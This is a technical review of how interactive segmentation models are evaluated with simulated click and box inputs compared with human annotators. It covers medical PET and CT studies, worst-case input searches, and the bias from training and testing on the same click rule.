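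## Robot users and human annotators in medical imaging

Doctors who outline a tumour on a scan may disagree about where it ends, or about whether a bright spot is a tumour at all, whereas people who cut a dog out of a photograph agree on which pixels are dog, even if they click in different places. The reference mask for a scan is therefore an opinion, usually that of one expert or a small group. A robot user has access to this mask when it chooses its clicks, but a human annotator does not.

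### Disputed reference masks

Experts can differ considerably on the same image. *nnInteractive* (Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) compared the outlines that a resident and a specialist in radiation oncology drew by hand around 12 tumours, and found a median Dice of 0.842 between the two. The nine residents in Reen and colleagues' study agreed somewhat better, with a mean Dice of 0.89 between pairs, but they were using interactive tools, which may have made their outlines more similar. *When Experts Disagree* (2025) reports significant differences between two annotators who traced blood vessels in about 2,000 small sections of brain angiograms (X-ray images of the vessels).

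Robot users often keep correcting a segmentation well past this level of agreement with the reference mask. Winter and colleagues, for example, stop theirs when the Dice score reaches 0.95 or after eight clicks. That target is reasonable for a liver or a kidney, which has a fairly clear edge. On tumours like the 12 above, a robot user that reached 0.95 would use its last clicks to match one expert's outline more closely than another expert would.

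The disagreement also affects the score. A PET scan shows where a radioactive tracer has collected in the body. Tumours take up a lot of tracer and look bright, but so do some healthy organs, such as the brain and the bladder. Suppose the reference mask contains 100 ml of tumour, and a doctor believes that another bright spot of 10 ml is a tumour too. The doctor clicks on it, and the system produces exactly the mask the doctor wants. That mask covers 110 ml, including the 100 ml in the reference mask, so the Dice score is 200/210, or 0.95. With a robot user, the same system could reach 1.00.

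The doctor aimed correctly, the system worked as it should, and the doctor may even be right about the spot. So when a robot user outscores people on medical scans, part of its lead may come from better clicks and part from basing those clicks on the same mask that is used for scoring. A tester who has masks from two experts could separate these effects by basing the robot user's clicks on one mask and scoring the result against the other. On the 12 tumours, a system that followed the robot user perfectly would then get a median Dice of only 0.84.

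### Eight annotators and 16 PET scans

Marinov and colleagues made the most direct comparison of robot users with medical annotators, using whole-body PET scans of cancer patients. Outlining every tumour on such a scan by hand can take more than an hour. In an earlier review, Marinov and colleagues cite an interactive method that cut this to about three minutes, which is a strong reason to want such tools and test them properly.

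Two studies each had four annotators from a medical background. In the first, all four worked on the same ten scans. In the second, four different people worked on six scans. All the annotators used the SW-FastEdit system, which produced a new mask after every pair of clicks. They placed ten clicks on tumours and ten on background in each scan and could not stop early, so their routine matched that of a robot user.

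Marinov and colleagues then ran four existing robot users on the same scans: the centre rule, the two random rules (one with equal probabilities, one weighted by distance) and one that clicks where the network is uncertain.

In the first study, about 25% of the annotators' clicks fell outside the reference mask, while none of the robot users' clicks did. The researchers give two causes. PET scans have low resolution, so tumours have blurry edges and some clicks land just beyond them. Other clicks land on separate bright areas that the reference mask leaves out.

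They describe this as experts disagreeing with the reference mask in a quarter of their clicks, but the study design may have raised that figure. The study used only the PET images, without the accompanying CT images that help show which organ a bright spot lies in. The annotators also had to place all ten tumour clicks. If the mask already looked right to them after six, the other four would have had no obvious target.

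Marinov and colleagues altered the centre rule to imitate these stray clicks. Their version displaces some clicks and puts others on bright areas outside the mask, affecting a quarter of all clicks in total. They also tried each change alone, again on a quarter of clicks. The table gives the user shift, which compares behaviour, and the Dice difference, which compares scores click by click. Both are in points of 0.01, and lower is better.

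| Robot user | User shift, study 1 | Dice difference, study 1 | User shift, study 2 | Dice difference, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre rule | 27.4 | 8.7 | 30.0 | 8.5 |
| Uncertainty | 35.0 | 10.0 | 31.7 | 9.0 |
| Weighted by distance | 28.5 | 9.2 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Equal probability | 29.5 | 11.6 | 30.0 | 7.5 |
| Displaced clicks only | 9.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Bright areas only | 11.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
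| Both changes | 6.8 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 3.7 |

User shift fell from 27.4 to 6.8, but some of that fall follows from the design. Two of the five measures behind the user shift directly concern clicks outside the mask, and Marinov and colleagues built their robot user to make such clicks about as often as people do. Matching people on the share of clicks that hit the mask can by itself lower the user shift by up to 5 points.

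The Dice difference is better evidence, because a robot user can make stray clicks at the right rate and still get the wrong scores. The difference fell from 8.7 to 3.6 in the first study, which the researchers had used to choose their settings, and from 8.5 to 3.7 in the second, which involved other people and other scans. The best of the older robot users in the second study had a difference of 7.0, and even compared with that, the reduction is nearly half.

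The correlation of 0.89 between user shift and Dice difference in the first study depended on all five measures of behaviour. Leaving out any one lowered the correlation below 0.8, so each measure seems to capture something relevant to the score.

Whether a remaining Dice difference of 3.6 is large depends on how much the annotators' scores differ from one another on the same scans. If they also differed by about 3.6, there would be little left to improve.

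The altered robot user strays about as often as people do, but probably not in the same way. It can displace a click much further than a blurry edge could explain. It chooses bright areas by brightness alone, so it can mark a patient's brain or bladder as a tumour, which no doctor would do. Several doctors might also wrongly mark the same doubtful spot, while the robot user's mistakes are scattered. This may not matter much for an average score, but it would matter to somebody who wants to know which spots a system and its users are likely to get wrong together.

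The studies are small, so their rankings of the older robot users are unstable. The one that chose points with equal probability had the worst Dice difference of the four in the first study but the second best in the second study. The altered robot user's advantage is more consistent, since it beat all four in both studies. But all the evidence comes from eight annotators, one kind of scan and one system. With only one system, the studies can't show whether robot users would rank competing systems incorrectly.

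### Twenty students and 404 CT slices

Magg and colleagues did compare several models, on a task with much less room for dispute. Their 20 medical students placed boxes and centre points on bones and metal implants in 404 slices from 49 CT scans of the wrist, lower leg, shoulder and hip.

The students' inputs lowered the Dice score by an average of 2.07 points for 2D models and 1.06 points for 3D models, compared with inputs computed from the reference masks. Both drops were statistically significant. The best model in each group stayed the best, but the effect varied widely between models.

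| Model | Inputs | Dice with computed inputs | Dice with students' inputs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM2.1 T (2D) | Box and point | 91.83 | 89.65 | −2.18 |
| MedicoSAM2D (2D) | Box and point | 91.27 | 86.53 | −4.74 |
| Med-SAM2 (3D) | Box | 79.56 | 77.05 | −2.51 |
| nnInteractive (3D) | Box and point | 75.92 | 75.59 | −0.33 |

The two 2D models were 0.56 points apart with computed inputs and 3.12 points apart with the students' inputs. In 3D the gap shrank instead, with Med-SAM2's lead over nnInteractive falling from 3.64 points to 1.46. A hospital comparing the 2D models on computed inputs alone might have judged them equal and chosen the one that performs worse with human inputs.

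The finding that the best models stayed best is also limited, because the study tested only the top performers among the 11 models with the students' inputs. A model that performs poorly with perfect boxes but only slightly worse with imperfect ones therefore could not have risen in the ranking.

### Why the students came so close to the robot user

The students' inputs typically differed from the computed ones about as much as they differed from each other. Their centre points were a median of 1.50 mm from the computed points, while two students' points for the same structure were a median of 1.37 mm apart. A student's box had a median IoU of 0.906 with the computed tight box and 0.901 with another student's box.

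People clicking on photographs did not come close to this, most likely because of a difference in instructions. Magg and colleagues gave the students written guidelines that told them to draw the tightest box around the structure and to click the point furthest from its edge. Their program used the same definitions, so students who followed the guidelines were applying the robot user's rule by hand.

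Before the main study, each student also practised by annotating between 18 and 34 slices and received written feedback. Those who departed from the guidelines had to correct their work, and the feedback continued until they applied the rules consistently. A radiologist with a new tool and a full list of patients would not get this training.

Bones are also easy targets. They show up bright on CT, mostly with a sharp edge, so the reference mask leaves little room for disagreement. The students did worse where the shape was awkward. Their points were a median of 0.73 mm off in the wrist, where many of the bones look round in a slice, and 3.35 mm off in the hip. Hip bones are bigger, which accounts for some of the difference, but Magg and colleagues point out that the hip bone can also look like an hourglass in a slice, so its centre isn't obvious.

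They accept that the results may not carry over to harder tasks such as finding tumours. *Disentangling Prompt Dependence to Evaluate Segmentation Reliability in Gynecological MRI* (2026) supports this caution, reporting that when a case is ambiguous, users differ more in where they place their inputs.

The drop of one or two points is therefore best read as the loss from carrying out the robot user's rule by hand. It doesn't include the loss from people following a different rule or having a different tumour in mind. The students overlooked some structures, leaving about 4% of all structures without a matching box or point, a mistake that a robot user never makes.

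These drops can't be compared directly with the 8.7-point Dice difference in the first PET study, though, so they don't show that the gap is several times larger on PET scans. In an average drop, scans on which people do better cancel out scans on which they do worse. This doesn't happen in the Dice difference, so the average drop would usually be smaller for the same data.

### Clinicians with newer systems

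Isensee and colleagues had a radiologist outline the 12 tumours mentioned above using nnInteractive, their model for 3D scans. The resulting masks had a median Dice of 0.853 with the resident's outlines and 0.794 with the specialist's, compared with 0.842 between the two experts. These figures did not differ significantly, and Isensee and colleagues conclude that the model performs at an expert level.

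With 12 tumours, such a test can easily miss a real difference of 0.05, so the conclusion is too strong. The result does show that scores depend heavily on whose outline serves as the reference mask. The same masks score 6 points higher against the resident's outline than against the specialist's, a larger difference than any drop in the table above.

Using nnInteractive also cut the average time to outline a tumour from 635 seconds by hand to 179 seconds. But Isensee and colleagues did not run a robot user on these tumours, so their study does not directly measure the gap between simulated and real inputs.

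With simulated scribbles, nnInteractive led its nearest rival by 23.8 Dice points. With scribbles that experts drew on heart scans, it led ScribblePrompt by 6.3 points, 87.3 to 81.0. The human scribbles may not explain the smaller lead, because the two tests used different scans and the simulated test gave the 2D models only a point on each slice. Still, it would be unwise to expect a 24-point lead in a hospital.

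Other live studies with clinicians also tend to compare a tool with manual work. Sporring describes one in which two radiologists used the MedSAM model on ten adrenal tumours, and another in which one physician outlined 933 hearts with RootPainter3D. By the last ten hearts, the physician needed 122 seconds with the tool, compared with 421 by hand. These results are useful to a hospital, but they don't show whether a robot user would have predicted them.

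The cost of studies with real users explains much of the gap in the evidence. *Interactive 3D segmentation for primary gross tumor volume in oropharyngeal cancer*, a study of throat tumours, simulates its users because training and validating a model at scale with real people is not feasible. It places clicks at random, weighted by distance from the edge of the error. On PET scans, Dice scores differed by 7.0 to 9.2 between the same kind of rule and real annotators.

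Simulated inputs are also used in a public contest, autoPET, whose data include the PET scans that Marinov and colleagues used. *autoPET IV challenge* (2025), an entry in the fourth edition, describes the contest's emphasis on human interaction, but a script generated all the clicks, ten on tumour and ten on background for each scan. The fifth edition supplies scribbles instead, and *BS* (2026), one of the entries, reports that most of the improvement came with the first scribble. If a doctor's first mark is more likely than a simulated one to land on a disputed spot, the simulation would differ from real use at the step that affects the results most.

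Reen and colleagues found a simple way to make a robot user stop more like a human, though it does not correct where the robot clicks. They ended the automatic test when the mask reached a Dice of 0.885, the quality of the masks that their residents had accepted. The residents agreed with one another at almost exactly that level, so beyond about that point, further clicks would be settling a difference of opinion.

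Even a robot user that clicks realistically and stops at the right point is working towards a fixed reference mask, while a doctor often has no fixed answer in mind. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees, among the effects that simulated users can't measure, along with fatigue and the time it takes to move through a scan. A doctor who sees a plausible outline around a blurry tumour might accept it, while a robot user would make five more clicks to match the edge to the reference mask. In that case the robot user would make the system look worse than it is. The doctor might also accept an outline that misses part of the tumour. To find out how often this happens, the paper recommends giving clinicians deliberately imperfect suggestions and recording whether they recover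 from them.

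## How much a score depends on which plausible input is given

A robot user that follows the centre rule always reacts to a given system output in the same way, so each test covers only one of the many input trajectories that people would produce. Moskalenko and colleagues argue that a good score on one trajectory can't guarantee that the system will perform well on the others.

Testing a single trajectory is still normal. *UniPro* gives each object one series of three clicks. Winter and colleagues add a little randomness by having their robot user draw 32 random points in the error region and keep the one furthest from the edge. On average, the chosen point lies deeper than about 97% of the region, so the robot user behaves much the same way every time.

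Adding more images wouldn't fix this. Any consistent bias would remain, and with only one user per image, there would still be no way to measure how much results vary between users.

### Average, spread and worst case

In a hypothetical example, ten people each click once on the same dog, nine on the body and one on the collar. A tester then runs their clicks through two systems.

| IoU | System A | System B |
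|---|---|---|
| Centre rule's click | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Each of the nine clicks on the body | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The click on the collar | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Average over the ten people | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Worst case | 0.30 | 0.78 |

With the centre rule, A leads by 0.09 and no failures appear. When people choose the clicks, its average lead shrinks to 0.02 and one user in ten gets a useless mask. To measure the values in the last three rows, a tester needs more than one click per image. Researchers have tried three ways of getting these clicks without recruiting new people for every system: testing every possible click, searching for the best and worst ones, and sampling from a model of human behaviour.

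### Trying every pixel

An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 1,048,576 possible positions for the first click. Moskalenko and colleagues ran a model once for each position, which took more than four hours on one graphics processor, and coloured each pixel by the IoU that a click there produced. For both models they examined, RITM and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), the IoU varied greatly within small regions of the same object.

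They attribute this to the model selecting a part instead of the whole. A click on a slice of pepperoni could mean the slice or the pizza, so a low score there may reflect a reasonable answer to an unclear request. They also found sharp changes in score within small, evenly coloured areas, which this explains less well, since a user who clicks a few pixels further left on a plain white plate still means the same thing.

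An exhaustive search is too slow for whole datasets, and it covers only the first click. Trying every pair of clicks on one image would take the same processor about 480 years.

### Searching for the best and worst clicks

Moskalenko and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a much faster one, which takes seconds. It relies on the fact that a neural network is differentiable: a program can calculate how the output would change if the input moved slightly in any direction. For the worst case, the search works like this:

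1. Place a click where the centre rule would.
2. Calculate which direction of movement would lower the overlap with the reference mask.
3. Move the click that way, and repeat for up to ten steps.
4. Keep the valid click with the lowest IoU, and start the next round from the mask it produces.

Reversing the direction in step 2 gives the best case. A click is valid if it marks something the current mask gets wrong, so an object click has to land on a missing part of the object. Without this constraint, the search for the best clicks tended to place them in gaps between the parts of an object. These clicks gave excellent masks, but no real user would make them.

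The team ran both searches on 23 model versions and five datasets. The table shows some results on their own photographs, as the average IoU (in percent) over the first ten clicks. SAM-HQ is a variant of SAM for finer outlines, SimpleClick is a model built for clicks, and B, L and H are increasing network sizes.

| Model | Worst clicks found | Best clicks found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleClick B | 91.85 | 94.97 | 3.12 |
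| RITM (HRNet-18) | 90.32 | 93.11 | 2.79 |
| SAM H | 88.90 | 93.93 | 5.04 |
| SAM-HQ L | 86.26 | 94.98 | 8.72 |
| SAM-HQ B | 79.63 | 94.16 | 14.53 |

SimpleClick B and SAM-HQ L score the same on their best clicks, but their scores differ by more than 5 points on their worst. SAM-HQ B scores a point higher than RITM on the best clicks but more than 10 points lower on the worst.

Across models, scores under the centre rule correlated strongly with best-case scores but did not reflect worst-case scores. Moskalenko and colleagues conclude that the usual test implicitly ranks models by the best quality they can reach.

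Some of that pattern arises because IoU can't exceed 1. If a model scores 0.94 under the centre rule, the best click can add at most 0.06, while the worst click can take away far more. The pattern still matters in practice because a tester can't infer the worst-case score from the centre-rule score.

The gap also shrinks as clicks accumulate. Any series of valid clicks eventually leads to an acceptable mask, though it may take many rounds. The position of a click therefore matters most to people who want to click only once or twice.

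### Sampling from a model of human clicks

A search for extremes doesn't show how often people would make such clicks. To estimate this, Antonov and colleagues use the clickability model they trained on real clicks to sort the pixels from least to most likely to be clicked. They then cut the list into ten groups, each with 10% of the total probability, so the group of least likely pixels contains many more pixels than the group of most likely ones.

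They then simulate ten users per image. Each user draws every click from its own group, for up to 20 rounds, and the test records how many clicks that user needs to reach 90% IoU. The average over the ten users represents a typical person, and the differences between them give the spread. Running this test on 33 versions of 11 methods took 2,400 hours of processor time.

This test produced their estimate that people need 5% to 29% more clicks than the centre rule, across all the models on the three largest datasets. The user who always chose unlikely pixels needed 3% to 79% more clicks than the one who always chose likely pixels.

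Antonov and colleagues evidently calculated the figure of 5% to 29% by averaging the percentage changes for individual images, so it can differ from the increase in total clicks. Suppose one image needs 1 click under the centre rule and 2 with a simulated person, and another needs 20 and 19. The changes of +100% and −5% average to +47.5%, yet the total is 21 clicks either way. In the paper's averages, the number of clicks changes by between −3% and +18%. The largest SAM needed 5.14 clicks on the COCO-MVal dataset under both methods, although its average percentage increase there was 7.6%.

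Hard images explain part of the difference. On COCO-MVal, which has 800 objects, the CFR-ICL model failed to reach 90% IoU within 20 clicks on 26 objects under the centre rule, but on about 15 with simulated people. This is probably because the centre rule can get stuck. If a click doesn't change the mask, the largest error stays the same, so the rule clicks on the same pixel again. A person would click somewhere else, and a randomly sampled click would also land elsewhere. On other datasets, failures were often more common with simulated people, so they don't have a general advantage over the centre rule.

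The models' ranking mostly stayed the same, but the top model changed on two of the three datasets. The table gives the average number of clicks (lower is better).

| Model | DAVIS, centre rule | DAVIS, simulated people | COCO-MVal, centre rule | COCO-MVal, simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR-ICL | **4.24** | 4.53 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| SAM 2, largest version | 4.30 | **4.39** | 3.40 | 3.42 |
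| SimpleClick L | 4.81 | 5.03 | **2.63** | 2.67 |
| SimpleClick H | 4.78 | 5.00 | 2.65 | **2.57** |

These leads are all smaller than 0.2 clicks, so few users would notice them. But papers often announce a new best model on margins this small.

Antonov and colleagues found no model with both the fewest clicks and the smallest differences between groups on every dataset, and they advise developers to choose by their own needs. The choice can be easier when one model's average is low enough to outweigh its larger differences between groups. On the TETRIS photographs, CFR-ICL needed 2.12 clicks on average, with a difference of 14% between the extreme groups, while the smallest SAM 2.1 needed 3.11, with a difference of 3%. Even a user who needed 14% more clicks than average with CFR-ICL would need fewer than the average user of SAM 2.1.

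Each simulated user also stays in one of the ten groups for the whole session, whereas a real person probably makes a typical click in one round and an odd one in the next. If so, the figure of up to 79% exaggerates the differences between people. The recorded clicks can't show whether this is true, because participants made only one click per image.

### Boxes drawn by 2,500 people

A box has a definite right answer, while a click can land anywhere on the object, so boxes might seem a safer input. *BREPS* (Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the largest study so far of boxes drawn by real people. The study used 500 images, 50 from each of ten datasets (seven general and three medical), and collected 50 boxes per image from 2,500 people, half on computers and half on phones. Each person saw the image for three seconds, then the target alone on a grey background for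 three seconds, and then drew one box on the full image from memory.

People on phones drew significantly less accurate boxes. The team gave all 25,000 boxes to 15 versions of SAM-like models. For the same model and image, the IoU of the resulting masks typically varied by about 15 points between users. Most of the standard deviations in their tables are between 8 and 17 points.

The average loss was much smaller. On the seven general datasets, most models scored about 3 to 6 points lower with people's boxes than with tight ones. The average loss can be small and the spread large if a few boxes give very poor results. For example, if 19 of 20 people get an IoU of 0.88 and the other gets 0.30, the average is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.13.

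The average loss was small, but it could change how the models ranked. With tight boxes, SAM-HQ 2 led the L version of SAM-HQ by 89.1 to 88.5. With people's boxes, SAM-HQ L led by 85.1 to 84.0 on phones and by a negligible 85.3 to 85.2 on computers.

One might expect the failures to come from careless boxes. To check, the team measured how far each box was from the tight box with a quantity called CIoU loss:

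X = 1 − IoU(box, tight box) + d²/c² + αv

Here d is the distance between the centres of the two boxes, and c is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle that contains both. The last term penalises differences in the boxes' proportions. X is 0 for a perfect box and grows as the box gets worse.

The quality of the box was a poor guide to the quality of the mask. On most datasets, the correlation between the two was 0.4 or less. That may be partly because most boxes were fairly good, which leaves little variation to correlate. An exhaustive search of about a million boxes per image, all centred on the object, points to another reason. It revealed large areas of high IoU with sudden edges and holes in them. Two boxes that differ by one pixel on one side can therefore give very different masks, and a sloppy box can give a better mask than a neat one.

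Magg and colleagues found similar failures among trained users. They showed their medical students some of the CT slices twice without telling them, and compared the masks from each pair of inputs. With the 2D models, the average Dice between the two masks was at least 0.93. But in one hip scan, two almost identical boxes from the same student led SAM 2.1 to produce 3D masks with a Dice of only 0.64. So a tiny movement can sometimes give even careful users a very different result, although they lose only a point or two on average.

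Magg and colleagues call a model robust if there is no significant correlation between how much the input moved and how much the mask changed. A model whose masks change erratically, however small the movement, will also pass this test. The smallest SAM 2.1, given a single point, counted as robust to one person's variation, although its pairs of masks had an average Dice of only 0.80, the lowest of the 3D models. The researchers do say that testers should look at sensitivity together with consistency and overall quality.

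### A search limited to human-like boxes

In *BREPS*, Moskalenko and colleagues also adapted the search for worst-case clicks to boxes. It starts from the tight box and moves the four coordinates for 50 steps. To keep the box plausible, they fitted a curve, a Gamma distribution, to the values of X in their user study. In effect, the search for the worst box tries to maximise

Dice loss of the mask + 0.1 × log p(X)

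where p(X) is the height of the fitted curve. The second part is the realism term. It lowers the total when a box is further from the tight one than people's boxes usually are, and also when it is suspiciously perfect. The curve peaks at an X of about 0.10. For an object 100 pixels wide and 50 high, that corresponds to a margin of nearly 2 pixels on every side. The average X is about 0.22, which corresponds to a margin of roughly 4 pixels.

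Across all models and datasets, the worst boxes lowered the IoU by about 30 points compared with the tight box, while the best raised it by only about 3. The table gives the IoU of four models on COCO-MVal, in percent. The column for people covers only the 50 objects in the user study, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little.

| Model | Tight box | People's boxes (± spread) | Worst box found | Best box found |
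|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM H | 87.5 | 85.1 ± 12.6 | 74.7 | 89.0 |
| SAM 2.1, largest version | 87.8 | 85.5 ± 13.1 | 59.8 | 90.1 |
| SAM-HQ H | 87.7 | 86.9 ± 10.3 | 76.7 | 89.5 |
| SAM-HQ 2 | 89.5 | 86.6 ± 13.3 | 66.6 | 91.7 |

The worst case can be informative or misleading. SAM-HQ 2 leads SAM-HQ H by almost 2 points on tight boxes, but its worst case is much lower, and the two are about level with people's boxes. Here the worst case was a useful sign that the lead on tight boxes might not hold with people. But SAM H and SAM 2.1 have almost the same average and spread with people's boxes, even though their worst cases are 15 points apart. A buyer who rejected SAM 2.1 for its worst case would be avoiding a weakness that hardly affected the 50 people who drew a box around each object.

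### Are worst-case inputs realistic?

One objection to these searches is that they find inputs nobody would give. In *BREPS*, Moskalenko and colleagues make this objection to the earlier search for clicks, which several of them worked on. They note that it can place clicks exactly on the edge of an object, where people rarely click. That search's validity rule excludes wrong clicks but still allows unlikely ones.

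The objection is even stronger for a series of clicks. Suppose each click a person makes has an independent 5% chance of being bad. The chance of ten bad clicks in a row, which is what the worst trajectory consists of, is then about one in ten trillion. But the earlier user study found that people could easily place a single click on a bad spot by accident, so the worst first click is a much more realistic warning than the worst ten.

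The realism term partly addresses this problem for boxes. A box is a single input, so the improbabilities don't multiply as they would over a series of inputs. The team also sampled random boxes from their fitted distribution and found no significant difference between these and the boxes people drew.

That check shows that the distribution is reasonable overall, but the search picks the worst-case boxes because they lower the score, not at random from that distribution. The term also depends only on X, so it treats all boxes at the same distance from the tight box as equally likely. A box that cuts off a dog's ears can have the same X as one that leaves a small margin all round. People probably don't make these two errors equally often, since the students in the study by Magg and colleagues tended to draw boxes almost 1 mm too wide and too high. If a model fails mainly when a box is too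 small, the search could report a failure that people would rarely cause.

The size of the effects suggests the same conclusion. People's boxes lowered most models' scores by 3 to 6 points on average, and the worst boxes lowered scores by about 30. The worst-case figure is best read as how far a plausible-looking box could lower a score, not how large a drop users should expect. It also doesn't account for correction, because the search ends before a user who sees a bad mask could redraw the box or add a click.

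Random jitter is a simpler way to vary the inputs, but it isn't necessarily more realistic. In *What Matters is the Prompt*, Lazo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on lung nodules, which are small growths seen on CT scans. They moved the centre point by 1 to 9 pixels and resized the tight box by between −3 and +9 pixels on each side. On single slices, most models got worse as the box grew, while MedSAM's average Dice stayed above 0.7. Although steadier, MedSAM scored lower than the other three models with exact boxes (0.79, against 0.87 to 0.89).

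Such a test is an easy way to find out which errors a model can tolerate. But for a nodule 10 pixels across, adding 9 pixels to every side gives a box with nearly eight times the area, and few radiologists would draw one that loose. To estimate how the model would score with real users, a tester would also have to know how often people make errors of each size.

### Which figure suits which decision

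The average is the right figure for decisions about total cost. A company that pays people to cut 100,000 products out of photographs cares about the total number of clicks, and an unlucky click on one photograph matters only for the extra seconds it takes. Sampling from a model of human clicks suits this purpose because it weights each input by how likely it is. The centre rule may be good enough for choosing between clearly different systems, since it mostly ranks them in the same order as sampling does.

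The spread in scores matters when each user depends on their own result. The maker of a phone app may prefer a system with a slightly lower average score if it works equally well for everyone. Researchers also need the spread to plan a user study. With a standard deviation of 13 points, the average score for 50 people's boxes on one image has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

A small spread does not by itself show that a system works well, because a system that always fails also has a small spread. On a collection of medical images, one version of the RobustSAM model had the smallest gap between the best and worst boxes, at 4 points, but its IoU with tight boxes was only 0.24.

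The worst-case score is useful to developers who want to find and fix weaknesses, and to buyers for whom one unnoticed failure would be serious. If a search finds a plausible box that ruins a mask, the weakness is real, but such a box may exist even when the search finds none, because a search that moves step by step from one starting point can miss it. Moskalenko and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *BREPS*.

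For many safety decisions, a percentile would be more useful than the single worst input. A hospital could ask what IoU 95% of its doctors' inputs would reach or exceed. Fifty real boxes per image are enough for a rough answer, and the result would reflect failures that users actually encounter without being determined by one unusual input.

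## Training and testing a system on the same robot user

Most interactive systems learn from a robot user before they are tested on one. If the same rule supplies the inputs both times, a high score may mean that the system has become good at finding objects from clicks, or that it has become good at exploiting patterns in that rule's inputs, which doesn't help people.

A centre-rule click gives more information than the label of one pixel, because it also marks the point furthest from the object's edge. In a made-up example, a dog covers positions 20 to 80 in a row of pixels. Its left edge is sharp, but its right edge is hidden in shadow. The centre rule clicks at 50. A network trained on such clicks finds the left edge 30 pixels away, puts the right edge at the same distance on the other side, and scores an IoU of 1.00 without detecting the right edge. If a person clicks at 40 instead,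 the network puts the right edge at 60 and its IoU drops to 0.67, an error that a test with the centre rule would not reveal.

A system ought to train on the kind of input it will get, so using one rule for both training and testing is not necessarily a mistake. *Iteratively Trained Interactive Segmentation* did this deliberately. Earlier networks had trained on seeds scattered without regard to the network's errors, but were tested with clicks aimed at those errors. Adding centre-rule corrections to the training cut the clicks needed for 85% IoU on one set of photographs from 5.4 to 3.8. The network's scores fell only slightly when it was tested with two looser rules, one of which clicked on any wrong pixel at random.

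That is reassuring, but they checked only the new network this way, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain would remain under another rule. Their training also still began with scattered seeds, which may have protected the network.

Three years later, Sofiiuk and colleagues observed that training on exact centre clicks "leads to overfitting to the NoC evaluation metric", meaning that the click count improves while the system gets worse in practice. They give no figures for this.

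### Five rules and 27 networks

Amrehn and colleagues ran the clearest test of the problem in 2019. The task was to outline liver tumours on CT slices, which a doctor has to do during a treatment that cuts off a tumour's blood supply. They varied the settings of five rules for placing seeds to get 27 configurations.

| Rule | Configurations | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, 10% with the wrong label | 1 | Nothing |
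| Random pixels, all with the right label | 3 | Number of seeds |
| Scattered seeds, after Xu and colleagues | 18 | Number of object and background seeds, area for background seeds |
| Random points in errors above a minimum size | 4 | Minimum size |
| Centre rule | 1 | Nothing |

The study trained one network on each of 27 configurations and tested every network on the inputs from all 27, which gave 729 average Dice scores. It used 90 slices, 81 for training and nine for testing.

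A robot user that corrects errors needs a mask to correct, but an untrained network can't produce a sensible one. To make the first training inputs, Amrehn and colleagues therefore let the robot users work with GrowCut, an older program that needs no training, and recorded the seeds. They chose GrowCut over GrabCut because GrowCut's results depend more heavily on careful seed placement.

As a result, the networks learned from corrections to another program's mistakes. The test seeds apparently came from the same kind of recording. If so, the experiment measures how well a network handles an unfamiliar pattern of seeds, but not how well it responds to corrections of its own mistakes.

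Amrehn and colleagues ranked the networks by their total score over all 27 sets of test inputs. Networks trained on scattered seeds took the first 13 places. The four trained on random points in large errors did well with that kind of input but less well with other kinds, and came 14th, 15th, 16th and 18th. The network trained on the centre rule came last.

However, the ranking is partly subject to the circularity that the experiment set out to measure. It favours scattered seeds because 22 of the 27 test configurations also scatter their seeds, while only one uses the centre rule. Suppose one network scores 0.70 under the rules that scatter seeds and 0.50 under the other two, and a second network scores 0.60 and 0.80. The first wins by 0.66 to 0.64 when scores are averaged over the 27 configurations, but the second wins by 0.68 to 0.62 when they are averaged over the five rules.

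Scattering the seeds also did not guarantee a good result, since eight of the 18 networks trained on the seeds of Xu and colleagues ranked below all four networks trained on large errors. The centre rule may have come last as much because of how many seeds it adds as because of where it puts them. It adds one seed per round, while some of the scattered configurations add 20. The comparison used nine test slices and one network per configuration, so chance could easily have moved a network several places in the ranking.

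In its abstract, the paper recommends spread-out seeds because they generalise. In its discussion, however, it argues that no general pattern will suit every use, so developers should train each network on a robot user that closely resembles the person who will operate it. The study's poster, *Interactive CNN Robot User Investigation for Medical Image Segmentation*, calls this resemblance "imperative".

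The two recommendations can be reconciled, because scattered seeds are safer when the developer doesn't know who will use the system, and a close match is better when the developer does. But the second recommendation needs evidence that a doctor's habits are distinctive and stable enough to copy. Amrehn and colleagues criticize most papers for never comparing their robot users with real people, but they don't make that comparison either.

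### Random clicks as a safeguard

Developers have mostly followed the first recommendation. Sofiiuk and colleagues start each training example with a random set of clicks, then add up to three clicks aimed at the network's errors. More corrections did not help. With a maximum of five or six, training sometimes collapsed and they had to repeat it. With six, the network also needed more clicks on the SBD photographs, 6.82 instead of 6.06.

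Schön and colleagues use nearly the same procedure for SkipClick, with up to 24 random points and three rounds of corrections. They explain that copying the test rule in training would prepare a model to score well on the metric, but a real person would click in other, less favourable positions. *Clore* (2026), a system for microscope images of tissue, still prepares its training examples with up to 24 random clicks of each kind and up to three corrections.

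All this makes training more varied, but the usual test can't show whether it helps real users. Sofiiuk and colleagues and Schön and colleagues both still count clicks under the centre rule. If training on random clicks made a network slightly worse with centre clicks but much better with people's clicks, the published score would show only the loss.

Training a model with the same click rule used in the test doesn't guarantee that it will outperform other models. According to Schön and colleagues, InterFormer's training clicks match the test clicks, but it needed 5.45 clicks to reach 90% IoU on the DAVIS images, while SkipClick needed 4.94.

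Some developers don't use the safeguard. *RBA*, the system for blood vessels in eye scans, is both trained and tested with simulated clicks at the centre of the thickest error. It outperforms three other ways of adapting the same underlying model. These were evidently trained on the same clicks, so using one robot user for training and testing gives no method an obvious advantage, though it could inflate all their scores.

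Contests give entrants a direct reason to copy the test. *Dynamic Prompt Generation for Interactive 3D Medical Image Segmentation Training* (Ndir, Pfefferle and Schirrmeister, 2025) describes a contest entry whose training imitates the organisers' click rule. For most objects, the contest supplied a box and then up to five clicks. For objects without a box, the entry assumed one covering the middle third of the scan.

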